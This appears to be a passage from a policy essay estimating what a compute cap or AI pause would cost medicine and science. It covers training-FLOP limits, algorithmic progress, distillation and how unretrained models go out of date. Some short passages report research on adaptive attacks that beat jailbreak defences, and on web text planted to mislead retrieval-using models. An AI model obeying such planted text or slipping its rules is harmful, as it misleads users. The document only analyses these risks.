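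Some of this may be possible without a more capable general model. Minikel and colleagues (2024) found that drugs are 2.6 times as likely to succeed when genetic evidence from humans links the target to the disease. Companies can use that evidence now, and narrow systems such as AlphaGenome may help them interpret it. Companies have a good deal of room to make better choices with existing tools.

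Amodei's point about methods is harder to answer with existing tools. Scannell and Bosley (2016) modelled drug discovery as a search in which researchers rank candidates by an imperfect test, such as an experiment in mice. A small improvement in how well the test predicts results in patients could be worth as much as screening ten or even a hundred times as many candidates. Today's molecule generators mainly supply more candidates. A system that worked out why mouse experiments fail to predict patients' results for a disease, and what to measure instead, would be worth much more, but no one has shown that an existing system can do this reliably.

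### Do trials set the pace?

The common reply to Amodei is that trials, recruitment and regulation determine how fast medicine advances, however capable the AI. Past improvements in discovery tools give this some support. Scannell and colleagues calculated in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950, even though chemists could make and test molecules far faster and the cost of reading DNA had fallen sharply.

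The slowness of trials is a weaker argument for a pause than it looks, because it delays the loss from a pause without reducing it. The loss would be smaller if good candidates were already waiting for patients, laboratories or money, since more candidates would then only lengthen the queue.

Amodei also has an answer to the reply itself. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and it takes many patients to detect a small effect. The standard formula for the size of a trial supports him. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two equal groups, each group needs about

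n = 15.7 · (σ ÷ Δ)²

patients, where Δ is the average improvement the drug causes and σ is how much the outcome varies from one patient to another. In the rentosertib trial σ was about 190 millilitres. If the true improvement is the 119 millilitres that the trial observed, a new trial would need about 40 patients per group. If the true improvement is half as large, it would need about 160. A drug that works twice as well needs a quarter of the patients.

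Some very effective drugs have moved through trials quickly. Imatinib blocks the abnormal protein that drives one kind of leukaemia. In its first trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients who took an adequate dose, and the FDA approved it in 2001, less than three years after the first patient took it. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome and had emergency authorisation before the end of 2020. Its main trial recorded 11 cases among vaccinated people and 185 among those given a placebo. Government funding also helped, as did the virus's rapid spread, which soon gave the trial enough cases to assess the vaccine.

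In slow diseases, a more effective drug can be tested on fewer patients, but this does not always make the trial shorter. The Alzheimer's drug lecanemab slowed patients' decline by 27 per cent in an 18-month trial of 1,795 people. Researchers could have tested a drug with twice the effect on about 450 people, but they would still have had to wait for the untreated patients to get noticeably worse.

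All of this supports the case against a pause only if more capable AI would find drugs with larger effects, and nobody has shown that it would. Researchers could test this cheaply by giving an older and a newer model the plans of several hundred phase 2 trials that have not yet reported, and asking each to predict which drugs will succeed. If the newer model did much better, companies could use it to drop bad candidates before giving them to patients, which would be direct evidence of a benefit that a pause would delay. If neither model did better than the historical success rate, the obstacle would more likely be a lack of patient data.

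### What may be out of reach

Both sides can agree that screening and most searches for antibiotics or new uses of old drugs don't need a new general model. Some inherited diseases are caused by a single known mutation, and the hard part is delivering and paying for a treatment. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia gave a baby a gene-editing therapy made for his own mutation about six months after they began designing it, and a better model might have saved them a few weeks.

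Amodei expects powerful AI to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer deaths by 95 per cent or more, prevent Alzheimer's and double the human lifespan. He has a plausible reason to think today's tools will fall short on Alzheimer's and many cancers, because researchers still disagree about what goes wrong first in Alzheimer's, and tumours keep changing. Companies have tested many Alzheimer's drugs, and the best only slow the disease modestly. More molecules aimed at the same few targets are unlikely to change that.

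Ageing is the hardest case, because Bostrom's argument against delay depends on it and no existing system is close to a treatment. Supporters of a short pause can concede this and still doubt that a few more years of AI progress would produce a treatment. Even testing one is slow. Researchers have planned a six-year trial with 3,000 people to test whether metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, delays the diseases of old age, but they have struggled for a decade to pay for it.

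Amodei suggests getting round this with a reliable biomarker of ageing, perhaps one measurable in the blood, that would show within months whether a treatment was working. Several laboratories already sell or study such "clocks", but researchers would have to follow people for years to show that slowing the clock also makes them live longer or stay healthier. A more capable model might avoid much of that wait by finding a better clock in existing blood samples from people whose later health is on record. Existing models can search the same samples, and until someone seriously tries this with both kinds of model, it is hard to say how much of the delay in treating ageing would be due to a pause.

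## What training below a compute cap could still deliver

Under a compute cap, researchers could keep training new systems, for example to search stored blood samples for a better measure of biological ageing, as long as each training run stayed below the limit. How much medicine and science would lose depends on how much compute useful systems need to train, and on how much developers improve the results they get from the same amount of compute.

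### Measuring a training run

Engineers can estimate the size of a run from the number of parameters in the model and the number of tokens it learns from:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter used. The model needs one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese general model from December 2024, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The run therefore took about 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

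Inspectors could check such a figure by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

### Which models fit under MIRI's cap

MIRI's draft treaty sets two thresholds for training compute. Developers need no permission for training runs below 10^22 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they must submit their code and data for review, use only approved methods, and get written consent from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The treaty forbids training above 10^24 FLOP unless its technical body grants an exemption.

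| Model | Purpose | Training FLOP | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Protein structures | 3 × 10^21 | Free |
| GraphCast | Weather | Up to 2 × 10^22 | Free or needs approval |
| Evo 2, small version | DNA | 1 × 10^23 | Needs approval |
| ESM3, largest version | Proteins | 1.07 × 10^24 | Needs an exemption |
| Evo 2, large version | DNA | 2.2 × 10^24 | Needs an exemption |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General | 4 × 10^24 | Forbidden |
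| gpt-oss-120B | General | 5 × 10^24 | Forbidden |

The figures for the two general models come from Scher and colleagues. The others are developers' own figures or estimates based on parameters, tokens or hardware. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, and gpt-oss-120B is a model whose weights OpenAI released in 2025. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, can design new proteins. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute and its partners, was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA.

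The cap would have allowed AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast, as well as programs that read mammograms, which are usually even smaller. The largest versions of ESM3 and Evo 2 would have exceeded it, but not by much. EvolutionaryScale could have brought ESM3 under the cap by cutting its training run by 7 per cent. So far, the cap would have restricted narrow AI only a little, though it would restrict it more if biologists wanted models ten times as large.

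The draft also allows exemptions for medical technology, self-driving cars and other uses that the technical body considers safe, even above 10^24 FLOP. Either the United States or China could veto an exemption. To get one, a group of hospitals that wanted to train a large model on patients' records would have to give the treaty's staff supervised access to those records, and some hospitals might prefer not to train the model.

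Scher and colleagues also limit further training of an existing model to 10^23 FLOP, not counting the original run. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, that is enough to train on 450 billion more tokens, or 45 million scientific papers of 10,000 tokens each. A university could therefore adapt an existing general model to its field, which would probably be more useful than training a much weaker general model from scratch.

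### What the same cap would buy later

Algorithmic progress makes a fixed cap more generous each year. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor g every year, then after t years a run at the cap does what a larger run would have done at the start:

equivalent FLOP = cap × g^t

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP. The last column of the table shows how long developers limited to 10^24 FLOP would take to match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

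| Yearly gain in efficiency | What 10^24 FLOP is worth after five years | Years to match a 10^26 model |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.2 × 10^25 | 6.6 |
| 3-fold | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | 7.8 × 10^27 | 2.6 |

People would still have the existing frontier models during those years. At a 3-fold gain, new general models trained under the cap would be weaker than the existing ones for more than four years, so they would add few new abilities. Catching up with GPT-6 Astra would take nearly six years if training it took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That estimate assumes 100,000 chips each did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for five months, which is roughly in line with Fithian's description. Efficiency gains in narrow models could help sooner, because a more efficient method for predicting protein structures, for example, is useful straight away.

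Published estimates of the yearly gain differ widely. Scher and colleagues use 3-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models in which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain a year, with a confidence interval from about 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report* gives 2 to 6, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives estimates from 4 to 8, depending on the model family and the definition of progress, but some are so uncertain that they are consistent with almost no progress.

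*The Closing Window* cites the widest range of estimates, from 3-fold to 60-fold gains per year. A 60-fold gain every year would multiply the value of the cap by nearly 800 million in five years, so it isn't reasonable to extend the highest estimates that far.

### Why progress might slow under a cap

All these rates come from years when training runs were growing quickly. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether the gains depend on that growth. They removed well-known improvements from small models, one at a time and together, and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Even with estimates for improvements they did not test, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency at small scale, whereas an earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023.

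Most of the difference seems to come from improvements that help large models more than small ones. The biggest was the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The researchers extrapolate that it would need about 350 times as much at the scale of 2023. Developers therefore gained more from this one invention as they built larger models, and the usual method of measurement counts those growing gains as steady algorithmic progress.

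A cap would end that part of the gain. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, improvements that help equally at every scale made training only 2.6 times as efficient in 11 years, or about 9 per cent a year. At that rate, after five years 10^24 FLOP would be equivalent to about 1.5 × 10^24, instead of the 2.4 × 10^26 in the table.

This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because it leaves out better training data and post-training. Another invention as good as the transformer would also help models at the cap. The experiments used tiny models, with at most 29 million parameters, so the figures for large ones are extrapolations. Two of Meta's models suggest that progress at a fixed scale can be fast. Llama 2 70B, from July 2023, took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and Llama 3 8B, from April 2024, took about 7 × 10^23. Meta reported that the chat version of Llama 2 70B solved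 26 per cent of a set of short programming problems, while the chat version of Llama 3 8B solved 62 per cent. Meta had trained the newer model on over seven times as many tokens, including more code.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the size of the training run, so capabilities eventually stagnate once compute stops growing. But it also suggests that researchers facing a long-term limit on compute might look for methods that suit small runs, as some university laboratories already do. Progress in such methods may have been slow partly because the best-funded researchers had little reason to work on them.

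Progress also depends on compute because researchers need it for experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model this for the "time horizon", a measure from the research organisation METR. A model with a one-hour time horizon can complete, with a stated reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The forecast combines two equations:

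Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here Y is the time horizon, C the compute used for training, A the efficiency of the algorithms and E the compute used for experiments. F converts effective compute into a time horizon, β describes how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ how strongly research responds to extra experiments. In the long run, A can grow only in proportion to the growth of E. Since C and E have grown together, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

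Whitfill and colleagues apply this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. AI then reaches a one-month horizon at 50 per cent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80 per cent reliability seven years later than the old trend implies. The forecast may put these dates too late, because it assumes that horizons double every seven months, and METR's January 2026 update found that they had doubled about every three months since 2024. The delay matters more here than the dates, because it comes from a slowdown much milder than a cap.

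Completely halting the growth of experimental compute would have a larger effect. If β is close to 1, the second equation then gives roughly linear progress instead of exponential. Starting from the 3.5-fold yearly gain that Whitfill and colleagues estimate, algorithms would become about 7 times as efficient in five years, compared with 525 times if that yearly gain continued. A cap on single runs might not have this effect, because companies could use more chips for many small experiments.

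The forecast depends heavily on the assumption that research is limited by compute and not by labour. If AI systems could find better algorithms by analysing past experiments more thoroughly, progress could continue without more compute. The evidence for the forecasting model is also thin. The model fits two families of AI models well, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, but its estimate of 3.5-fold has a confidence interval from about 2 to 37.

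In those two families, training with ten times as much compute and the same methods lengthens the time horizon about 2.8-fold. A model trained at the cap would therefore handle tasks only about an eighth as long as those a 10^26 FLOP model could handle with the same methods.

MIRI's restrictions on algorithm research would slow progress further, though research into specific uses, such as diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal. If governments could enforce the restrictions, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP in the tenth year would have little more general ability than one trained with the same compute in the first, while methods for narrow AI might keep improving. A new way of training protein models would presumably be forbidden if it also worked for language models, so the restrictions would hold back some narrow research too.

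### Learning from a larger model

Distillation lets a small model gain abilities that would be hard to learn by itself. Developers have a large "teacher" model answer many questions, then train a small "student" model to produce the same answers. The student trains on each step of the teacher's reasoning, which is more informative than learning only whether a final answer was right.

In 2025 DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning on Qwen 2.5, a general model with 32 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. It trained one copy on about 800,000 answers, most of them generated by DeepSeek-R1, and another by reinforcement learning without a teacher. On a mathematics competition for strong American school pupils, the distilled copy scored 73 per cent, the other copy 47 and R1 itself 80. If the answers averaged 5,000 tokens and the copy was trained on each one twice,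 the distillation took about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, low enough to need no permission under MIRI's draft.

A compute cap is less strict than it looks because distillation is easy and the student's training run does not include the compute used to train the teacher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models from its data because it is meant to measure how a model's abilities relate to the compute of its final training run. During a pause, developers could use any existing frontier model as a teacher, if its owner allowed it, to produce small models for particular jobs.

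In distillation, a student model learns to copy a teacher model's answers, so it will rarely become much better than the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues at Apple (2025) found that distillation beats ordinary training only up to a certain amount of compute, which is higher for larger students. Without a pause, small models would keep improving because each new frontier model would be a better teacher. During a pause, they could approach the best existing model but would then stop improving, so people who use only small, cheap models would also lose out.

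A model trained on another model's answers can outperform it if developers can tell the good answers from the bad ones. Suppose a teacher model solves a type of problem once in ten attempts, and a proof checker identifies the successes. A student model trained only on those could succeed more often than the teacher. AlphaFold 2 improved in a similar way. Jumper and colleagues used an early version to predict structures for about 350,000 protein sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on these and on structures determined in laboratories. The new network was more accurate than one trained only on the laboratory structures. In fields without a reliable checker or confidence score, the student would also learn the teacher's mistakes.

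### A frontier budget for biology alone

Specialisation might recover some of the capability lost under a compute cap. An optimistic estimate is that a developer who used all of a frontier model's training compute and data on biology would gain a factor of 10 to 100 in that field. Such a figure follows if biology makes up 1 to 10 per cent of a general model's training and the rest adds nothing to its ability in biology.

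Even if the estimate is right, specialisation would help less under MIRI's cap than under a narrower ban. A run at the cap uses a hundredth of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run. A 100-fold gain from specialisation would make the new model as good at biology as a general model that people already have, and a 10-fold gain would leave it well behind.

A result in mathematics gives some support to the estimate. In 2022, Lewkowycz and colleagues at Google took a general model with 8 billion parameters and trained it further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. It solved 14 per cent of a set of competition problems, while PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, solved 9 per cent. Including its general training, the smaller model used about a fiftieth as much compute as PaLM.

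In medicine, specialist models also do better than general ones when compute is similar. BioMedLM, which Stanford researchers and the company MosaicML trained only on biomedical papers, answered 50 per cent of a set of medical licensing questions correctly in 2022. GPT-Neo, a general model of the same size that took slightly more compute, answered 33 per cent correctly. GPT-4 got more than 80 per cent the following year without special medical training, but it had probably used thousands of times as much compute. Its result shows that enough general training can beat a small specialist model, not that general training is more efficient.

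Specialisation seems to add less when the general model is already good. Jeong and colleagues (2024) compared medical language models with the general models they were built from. When each model was first given three solved examples, the medical version did significantly better in only 12 per cent of comparisons and significantly worse in 38 per cent, probably because the general models had already been trained on much of the medical literature.

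Biology also has too little text to use such a large compute budget. A run of 10^26 FLOP with about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio, would need around 18 trillion tokens. PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, lists roughly 40 million articles. At 10,000 tokens each, their full text would supply only about 0.4 trillion tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that training on the same text up to about four times works almost as well as training on new text, but that further repetition soon becomes almost useless.

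Developers could fill the gap with DNA and protein sequences, which are far more plentiful, but larger models do not always make better use of them. In ProteinGym, a large collection of laboratory measurements of the effects of mutations, the 650-million-parameter version of Meta's protein model ESM-2 predicts those effects slightly better than the 15-billion-parameter version. For this task, different measurements would probably help biologists more than a larger training run.

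The estimate also assumes that general training transfers poorly to science, but transfer depends on the training method. Huan and colleagues (2025) tested models given extra training in mathematics. Those trained by reinforcement learning often improved on science questions and other kinds of reasoning, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse outside mathematics. A model of biology would also need skills that biological data don't teach, such as writing code or running other programs, which Claude needed when it designed proteins.

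A gain of 10 to 100 is plausible for a well-defined skill that general models have hardly been trained on. It is probably too high for biology as a whole. None of these comparisons used a frontier budget. A company could test the estimate at a modest scale by training two models with 10^23 FLOP each, one on biology and one on general data, and having outside biologists give both the same problems.

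### Why the cap might have to fall

More efficient training would also bring dangerous models under the cap. If 10^24 FLOP could eventually produce a general model that helps amateurs make biological weapons, regulators would have to lower the cap to maintain the same level of safety. If training efficiency tripled each year, they would have to cut it to 10^22 FLOP after about four years. A little over a year later, the cap would forbid even a run the size of AlphaFold 2's. It would then exclude useful narrow systems, even though regulators had lowered it because of progress in general ones.

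General models cannot deliver the full benefit of cheaper training while the pause holds. A new model weaker than existing ones offers little except lower costs and more recent knowledge, and one stronger than all of them is what the pause was meant to prevent. Progress under a cap can therefore add lasting benefits mainly through narrow systems and through existing general models that developers adapt to particular jobs.

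*The Closing Window* argues that governments would need to restrict some research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Otherwise, people could eventually train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card, and limits on compute would become unworkable. These restrictions would let governments keep the cap where it is for longer, which would protect narrow AI from a falling limit. They would also slow progress in general models and in any narrow field that relies on the same methods.

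MIRI's draft also allows the limit to be lowered. The head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. This might be sensible for safety, but it would make long projects risky. A laboratory could spend two years collecting data for a protein model that takes 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and the limit could fall to 10^23 in the week before training began.

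Regulators could instead lower the limit for general models and keep a higher one for narrow models. Inspectors would then have to confirm that a large biology model was narrow. Even a narrow model can be dangerous. Evo 2's developers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, so that it would be less useful for making biological weapons. This also made it less useful to researchers who want to understand those viruses or design vaccines against them.

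## How models age when they are not retrained

During any long pause, people would rely for years on existing general models. These models will answer questions about Roman history as well in 2036 as they do today, but they will become less useful in four ways as the world changes.

The simplest problem with a model that is not retrained is that it has little or no record of elections, medicines or scandals after its knowledge cutoff. People also coin words and start to discuss new subjects. Answers that used to be right become wrong when programmers release a new version of a software library, a medical society revises a guideline or a parliament amends a law. Adversaries also have more time to learn the weaknesses of a model that never changes. These problems need different remedies, since a search engine can supply a missing fact in seconds but does nothing to stop an attacker.

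### Testing models on later text

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, trained a language model on articles published up to September 2017 and tested it on articles from 2018 and 2019. They trained a second model on the same amount of text, but included some from the test period. Each model had to predict every word of the test articles from the words before it, and the researchers compared their perplexity:

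perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) · Σ log P(word | earlier words) ]

Here N is the number of words, and P is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

The out-of-date model's perplexity was 6 per cent higher on one collection of news, 16 per cent on another and 8 per cent on abstracts of scientific papers. The gap grew over the two years, fastest for names and numbers, and faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle. A model 60 per cent larger made better predictions overall but went out of date just as quickly.

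Perplexity is a poor guide to how much users would notice, so Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) measured how much performance fell over time on eight practical tasks in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*. They trained GPT-2, a small model by today's standards, on labelled examples from one period and tested it on another. On a 100-point scale, the model lost only 0.3 points a year at predicting a restaurant's rating from the text of a review, but 7.7 points a year at identifying a politician's party from a tweet. After training on tweets from 2015, it scored 91 on tweets from that year and 48 on tweets from 2020. One reason is that Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and the reverse was true by 2020.

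Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) worked on a much larger scale in *TiC-LM*, using 114 monthly copies of the web from May 2013 to July 2024. They updated a 3-billion-parameter model month by month and tested each version on text from its own time and later. The table, calculated from their averages, shows how much higher perplexity was on later text, after adjusting for some months' text being harder to predict.

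| Text | Extra perplexity on later text |
|---|---|
| Documentation of PyTorch, a library first released in 2016 | 19% |
| General web pages | 17% |
| News | 11% |
| Programming questions on Stack Overflow | 10% |
| Wikipedia pages | 4% |
| Documentation of NumPy, a library dating from 1995 | About 0 |
| Answers to mathematics questions | About 0 |

The averages mix gaps of a few months with gaps of several years, so they show which subjects age fastest but do not give a yearly rate. The difference between subjects is still large. An existing model would remain as good at most mathematics as it is now, while a programmer using a new, fast-changing library would notice the model's age much sooner.

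### Revised guidelines, laws and libraries

Medical guidelines are a good test of how a model performs as the world changes because medical societies publish dated versions. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, compared successive versions and wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that had changed. Each question had one answer that matched the latest version and another that matched an older one. Without looking anything up, GPT-5 chose the current answer 71 per cent of the time and the outdated one 15 per cent.

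Accuracy was gradually lower for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that this is because authors cite an established guideline for years, so it appears in the training data far more often than a new one. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) found a similar bias towards older information in eight models, using 512 medical questions whose answers had changed as evidence accumulated. In law, Dahl and colleagues (2024) found that chatbots made more errors about the US Supreme Court's newest and oldest cases than about those in between, and inferred that the models' knowledge of legal doctrine may be several years out of date.

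A model's knowledge is older in practice than its cutoff suggests, so models would already give some outdated answers when a pause began. The pause would make outdated answers more common each year, but it would not cause the initial errors, which newly trained models also make.

Software changes faster than medicine. *Generative Compilation* (2026) draws 30 realistic programming tasks from the 100 most downloaded Rust packages that had released a significant new version in the previous six months. Each task requires functions that had changed. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) tests whether models can write code that works with a particular version of a Python library. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the best models succeeded on that test only 48 to 51 per cent of the time. Newer models may do better, but a frozen one would face more unfamiliar versions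 every year.

### When patients or equipment change

Narrow clinical models age too, sometimes suddenly. Nestor and colleagues (2019) studied models that predict deaths in intensive care at a Boston hospital, which replaced its record-keeping software in 2008. They measured the chance that a model gives a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For one common type of model, this fell by 0.29 after the change, although the patients were much the same. The fall was only 0.06 when the researchers grouped the raw entries into medical concepts, such as heart rate, that mean the same in any software.

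De Vries and colleagues (2023) tested a commercial AI program on mammograms from a regional breast screening programme in Britain. After a software upgrade to the X-ray machines, the program would have recalled about three times as many women for further tests. The program needed a new threshold for each version of the machines' software.

Changes in patients can be just as disruptive. Wong and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts from a widely used sepsis alarm in 24 American hospitals as the first Covid-19 patients arrived. Daily alerts rose by 43 per cent even though the hospitals had 35 per cent fewer patients. Some alerts were probably justified, since many of the new patients were gravely ill, but nurses find it hard to act on an alarm that goes off so often.

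Ageing can also be slow and easy to miss. Davis and colleagues (2017) trained models to predict kidney injury using admissions to American veterans' hospitals in 2003, then tested them on the next nine years. The models still ranked patients correctly, but they increasingly overestimated everyone's risk. If a model predicts a 10 per cent risk and the true risk has fallen to 6, a hospital that treats everyone above 8 per cent will treat many people unnecessarily.

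These problems do little to weaken the case for a pause, because hospitals can usually fix them while frontier training stops. An ordinary computer can correct the kidney models in minutes by adjusting a few numbers, and even retraining a program that reads mammograms takes far less compute than any proposed cap. The main obstacles are collecting recent data, noticing that accuracy has fallen and getting a regulator to approve the new version. A rule that stopped all training, however small, would make these faults permanent.

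### Attackers and a model that never changes

People can find ways to beat a fixed system if they study it for long enough, as happened with the Go program KataGo. KataGo plays far better than any human, but Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a second program specifically to beat it that won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo. The second program used an odd encircling strategy that weak human players can easily counter. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the strategy and beat a superhuman program without a computer's help. Other researchers later trained KataGo to resist the attack, but newly trained attack programs could still beat it.

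Chatbots have the same problem. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attempts to make a model ignore its rules. Most of the defences had stopped nearly all attacks in their inventors' own tests, but the researchers got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time by adapting their attacks to each one.

During a pause, a successful attack on a popular model could work for years, so criminals would have more reason to invest in finding one. New models force attackers to redo some of their work, though not all of it, since some attacks work on several models. A company limited to inference could still add filters around the model and ban abusive users. If the rules allowed light post-training, it could also train the model to refuse known attacks. Defenders would also have more time to study the same model. It is unclear whether attackers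 or defenders would benefit more, because nobody seems to have followed one unchanged chatbot for several years while people tried to break it.

### Giving the model current documents

The cheapest remedy for missing facts is retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Lazaridou and colleagues found early evidence that it works. They asked two models questions about news articles from 2009 and supplied the relevant article with each question. The model whose training data ended in 2008 scored exactly the same as the model whose data ended in 2009.

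Web search also helps when nobody knows in advance which document is relevant. Vu and colleagues (2023) put Google results into GPT-4's prompt and more than doubled its accuracy on a set of questions that included many about recent events. Search helped less in medicine. When Guan and colleagues gave models search tools for the questions about guidelines, the effect ranged from a loss of 3 per cent to a gain of 14 per cent.

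A model that finds the right document must still use it correctly. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions to medical recommendations. For each revision, the models were given the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline. The table shows how often the models recognised that the advice had changed, how often their answers were medically correct, and how often their answers included everything important in the new advice.

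| Model | Recognised the change | Medically correct | Fully applied the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, a small model | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

Even Sol was wrong about one time in twelve when given the new evidence. Typical errors were leaving out a condition that patients must meet, or stating a recommendation more strongly than the guideline does. The small model did worst when new advice replaced old advice outright. It recognised 94 per cent of these replacements but fully applied only 41 per cent. Telling it to prioritise the new evidence made its answers slightly more accurate but did not significantly increase how often it fully applied the change. Another AI model graded the answers. Two clinicians checked 300 of them and found the same kind of gap. They judged 61 of the 144 incomplete answers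 to be medically wrong.

Models also often write outdated code after a library changes. Ashik and colleagues took 270 changes made to Python libraries after the models' training cutoffs and had 11 models write short programs using the changed functions. Given a brief description of the change, the models adopted it 75 per cent of the time, but only 43 per cent of those programs ran. Multiplying the two averages suggests that about a third of all attempts succeeded. With full documentation, 66 per cent of the programs that adopted the change ran, and prompting the models to reason through the task and check their work added about 11 percentage points. The models often used the old function or parameters that did not exist. Most of the models tested were small or already dated, so a current frontier model would probably do better.

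Programmers can catch a model's outdated answers more easily than doctors can. A compiler or an automatic test immediately rejects many outdated function calls, and the model can try again, but there is no similar check for an outdated dose. Even in software, people can miss a function that still runs but now gives a different result.

New concepts are harder to supply to an old model than new facts. Lazaridou and colleagues looked at words that had become common only after the training period, such as "Novichok". The model's perplexity, which is lower when it predicts text better, was 695 the first time such a word appeared in an article and 76 the second time, if the first was still in the text the model could see. The second figure is still more than three times the average for all words. A page of explanation may be enough for one new word, but a new branch of biology might rest on thousands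 of papers, and neither a model nor a biologist could do research in it after reading only a few pages. Models can now take in far more text at once than in 2021, which helps, but rereading a long document for every question takes a lot of computation.

Retrieval also makes the fourth kind of ageing worse. A model that reads web pages can come across text that an attacker wrote to mislead it, and the attacker can test the wording against the same model for as long as the pause lasts.

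### Changing the weights

Editing single facts is the most precise way to update a model without retraining it. Meng and colleagues (2022) found a way to identify the weights that matter most for a fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, and change them slightly so that the model gives a different answer. But Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that edited models could usually repeat a new fact, such as the name of a new prime minister, but often failed questions that depended on it, such as whom the prime minister is married to. Gupta and colleagues (2024) found that models given many edits in a row gradually forgot earlier edits, then lost their general abilities. Editing may be useful for correcting a few dangerous errors, but not for keeping a model up to date with ten years of news.

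Light post-training does better when the task is narrow and someone has labelled recent examples. In the experiment by Luu and colleagues, the model from 2015 scored 48 on political tweets from 2020. Training it further on many unlabelled tweets from that year raised the score only to 51, whereas training it on labelled ones raised it to 78. A company could therefore keep a model that sorts customer complaints up to date by labelling a few thousand new ones each year.

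The same method works badly for teaching a general model new facts. Wu and colleagues (2024) trained models using OpenAI's and Google's commercial fine-tuning services. On average, the models then correctly answered 37 per cent of reworded questions about new information, and only 19 per cent when the training was meant to replace something they had already learned, such as an old medical guideline.

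Continued training on large amounts of new text is the most thorough remedy. It can make the model forget what it learned earlier, so developers mix in old text, which they call replay. In experiments by Li and colleagues, a good method was to train on half new and half old text each month and gradually reduce the size of the changes to the weights. The updated model predicted web text from all periods about as well as new models trained from scratch roughly every two years, and it took 2.6 times less compute.

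The updated model did not match the retrained models on everything. It scored 49.3 on a set of general tests, compared with 50.6 for the last model trained from scratch. Replaying old text helped with mathematics and NumPy but hurt with Stack Overflow and PyTorch, where old text is more often wrong. The models were small and the researchers mostly measured perplexity, so it is uncertain how well the recipe would work on a frontier model.

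### What a refresh would cost

Suppose a developer wants to train an existing model with 50 billion active parameters on one trillion tokens of recent text. By the usual formula, this takes

6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^12 = 3 × 10^23 FLOP

If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 1,000 chips would finish in about nine days. Renting them at $2.50 per chip-hour would cost around half a million dollars. Preparing the data and testing the result would add to that, but money would not be a serious obstacle.

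The law might prevent a refresh, depending on whether its compute cap includes the original training. The refresh alone uses less than a third of a 10^24 FLOP cap. But if the original training used 15 trillion tokens, it took 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the same cap on the combined total would rule out any update.

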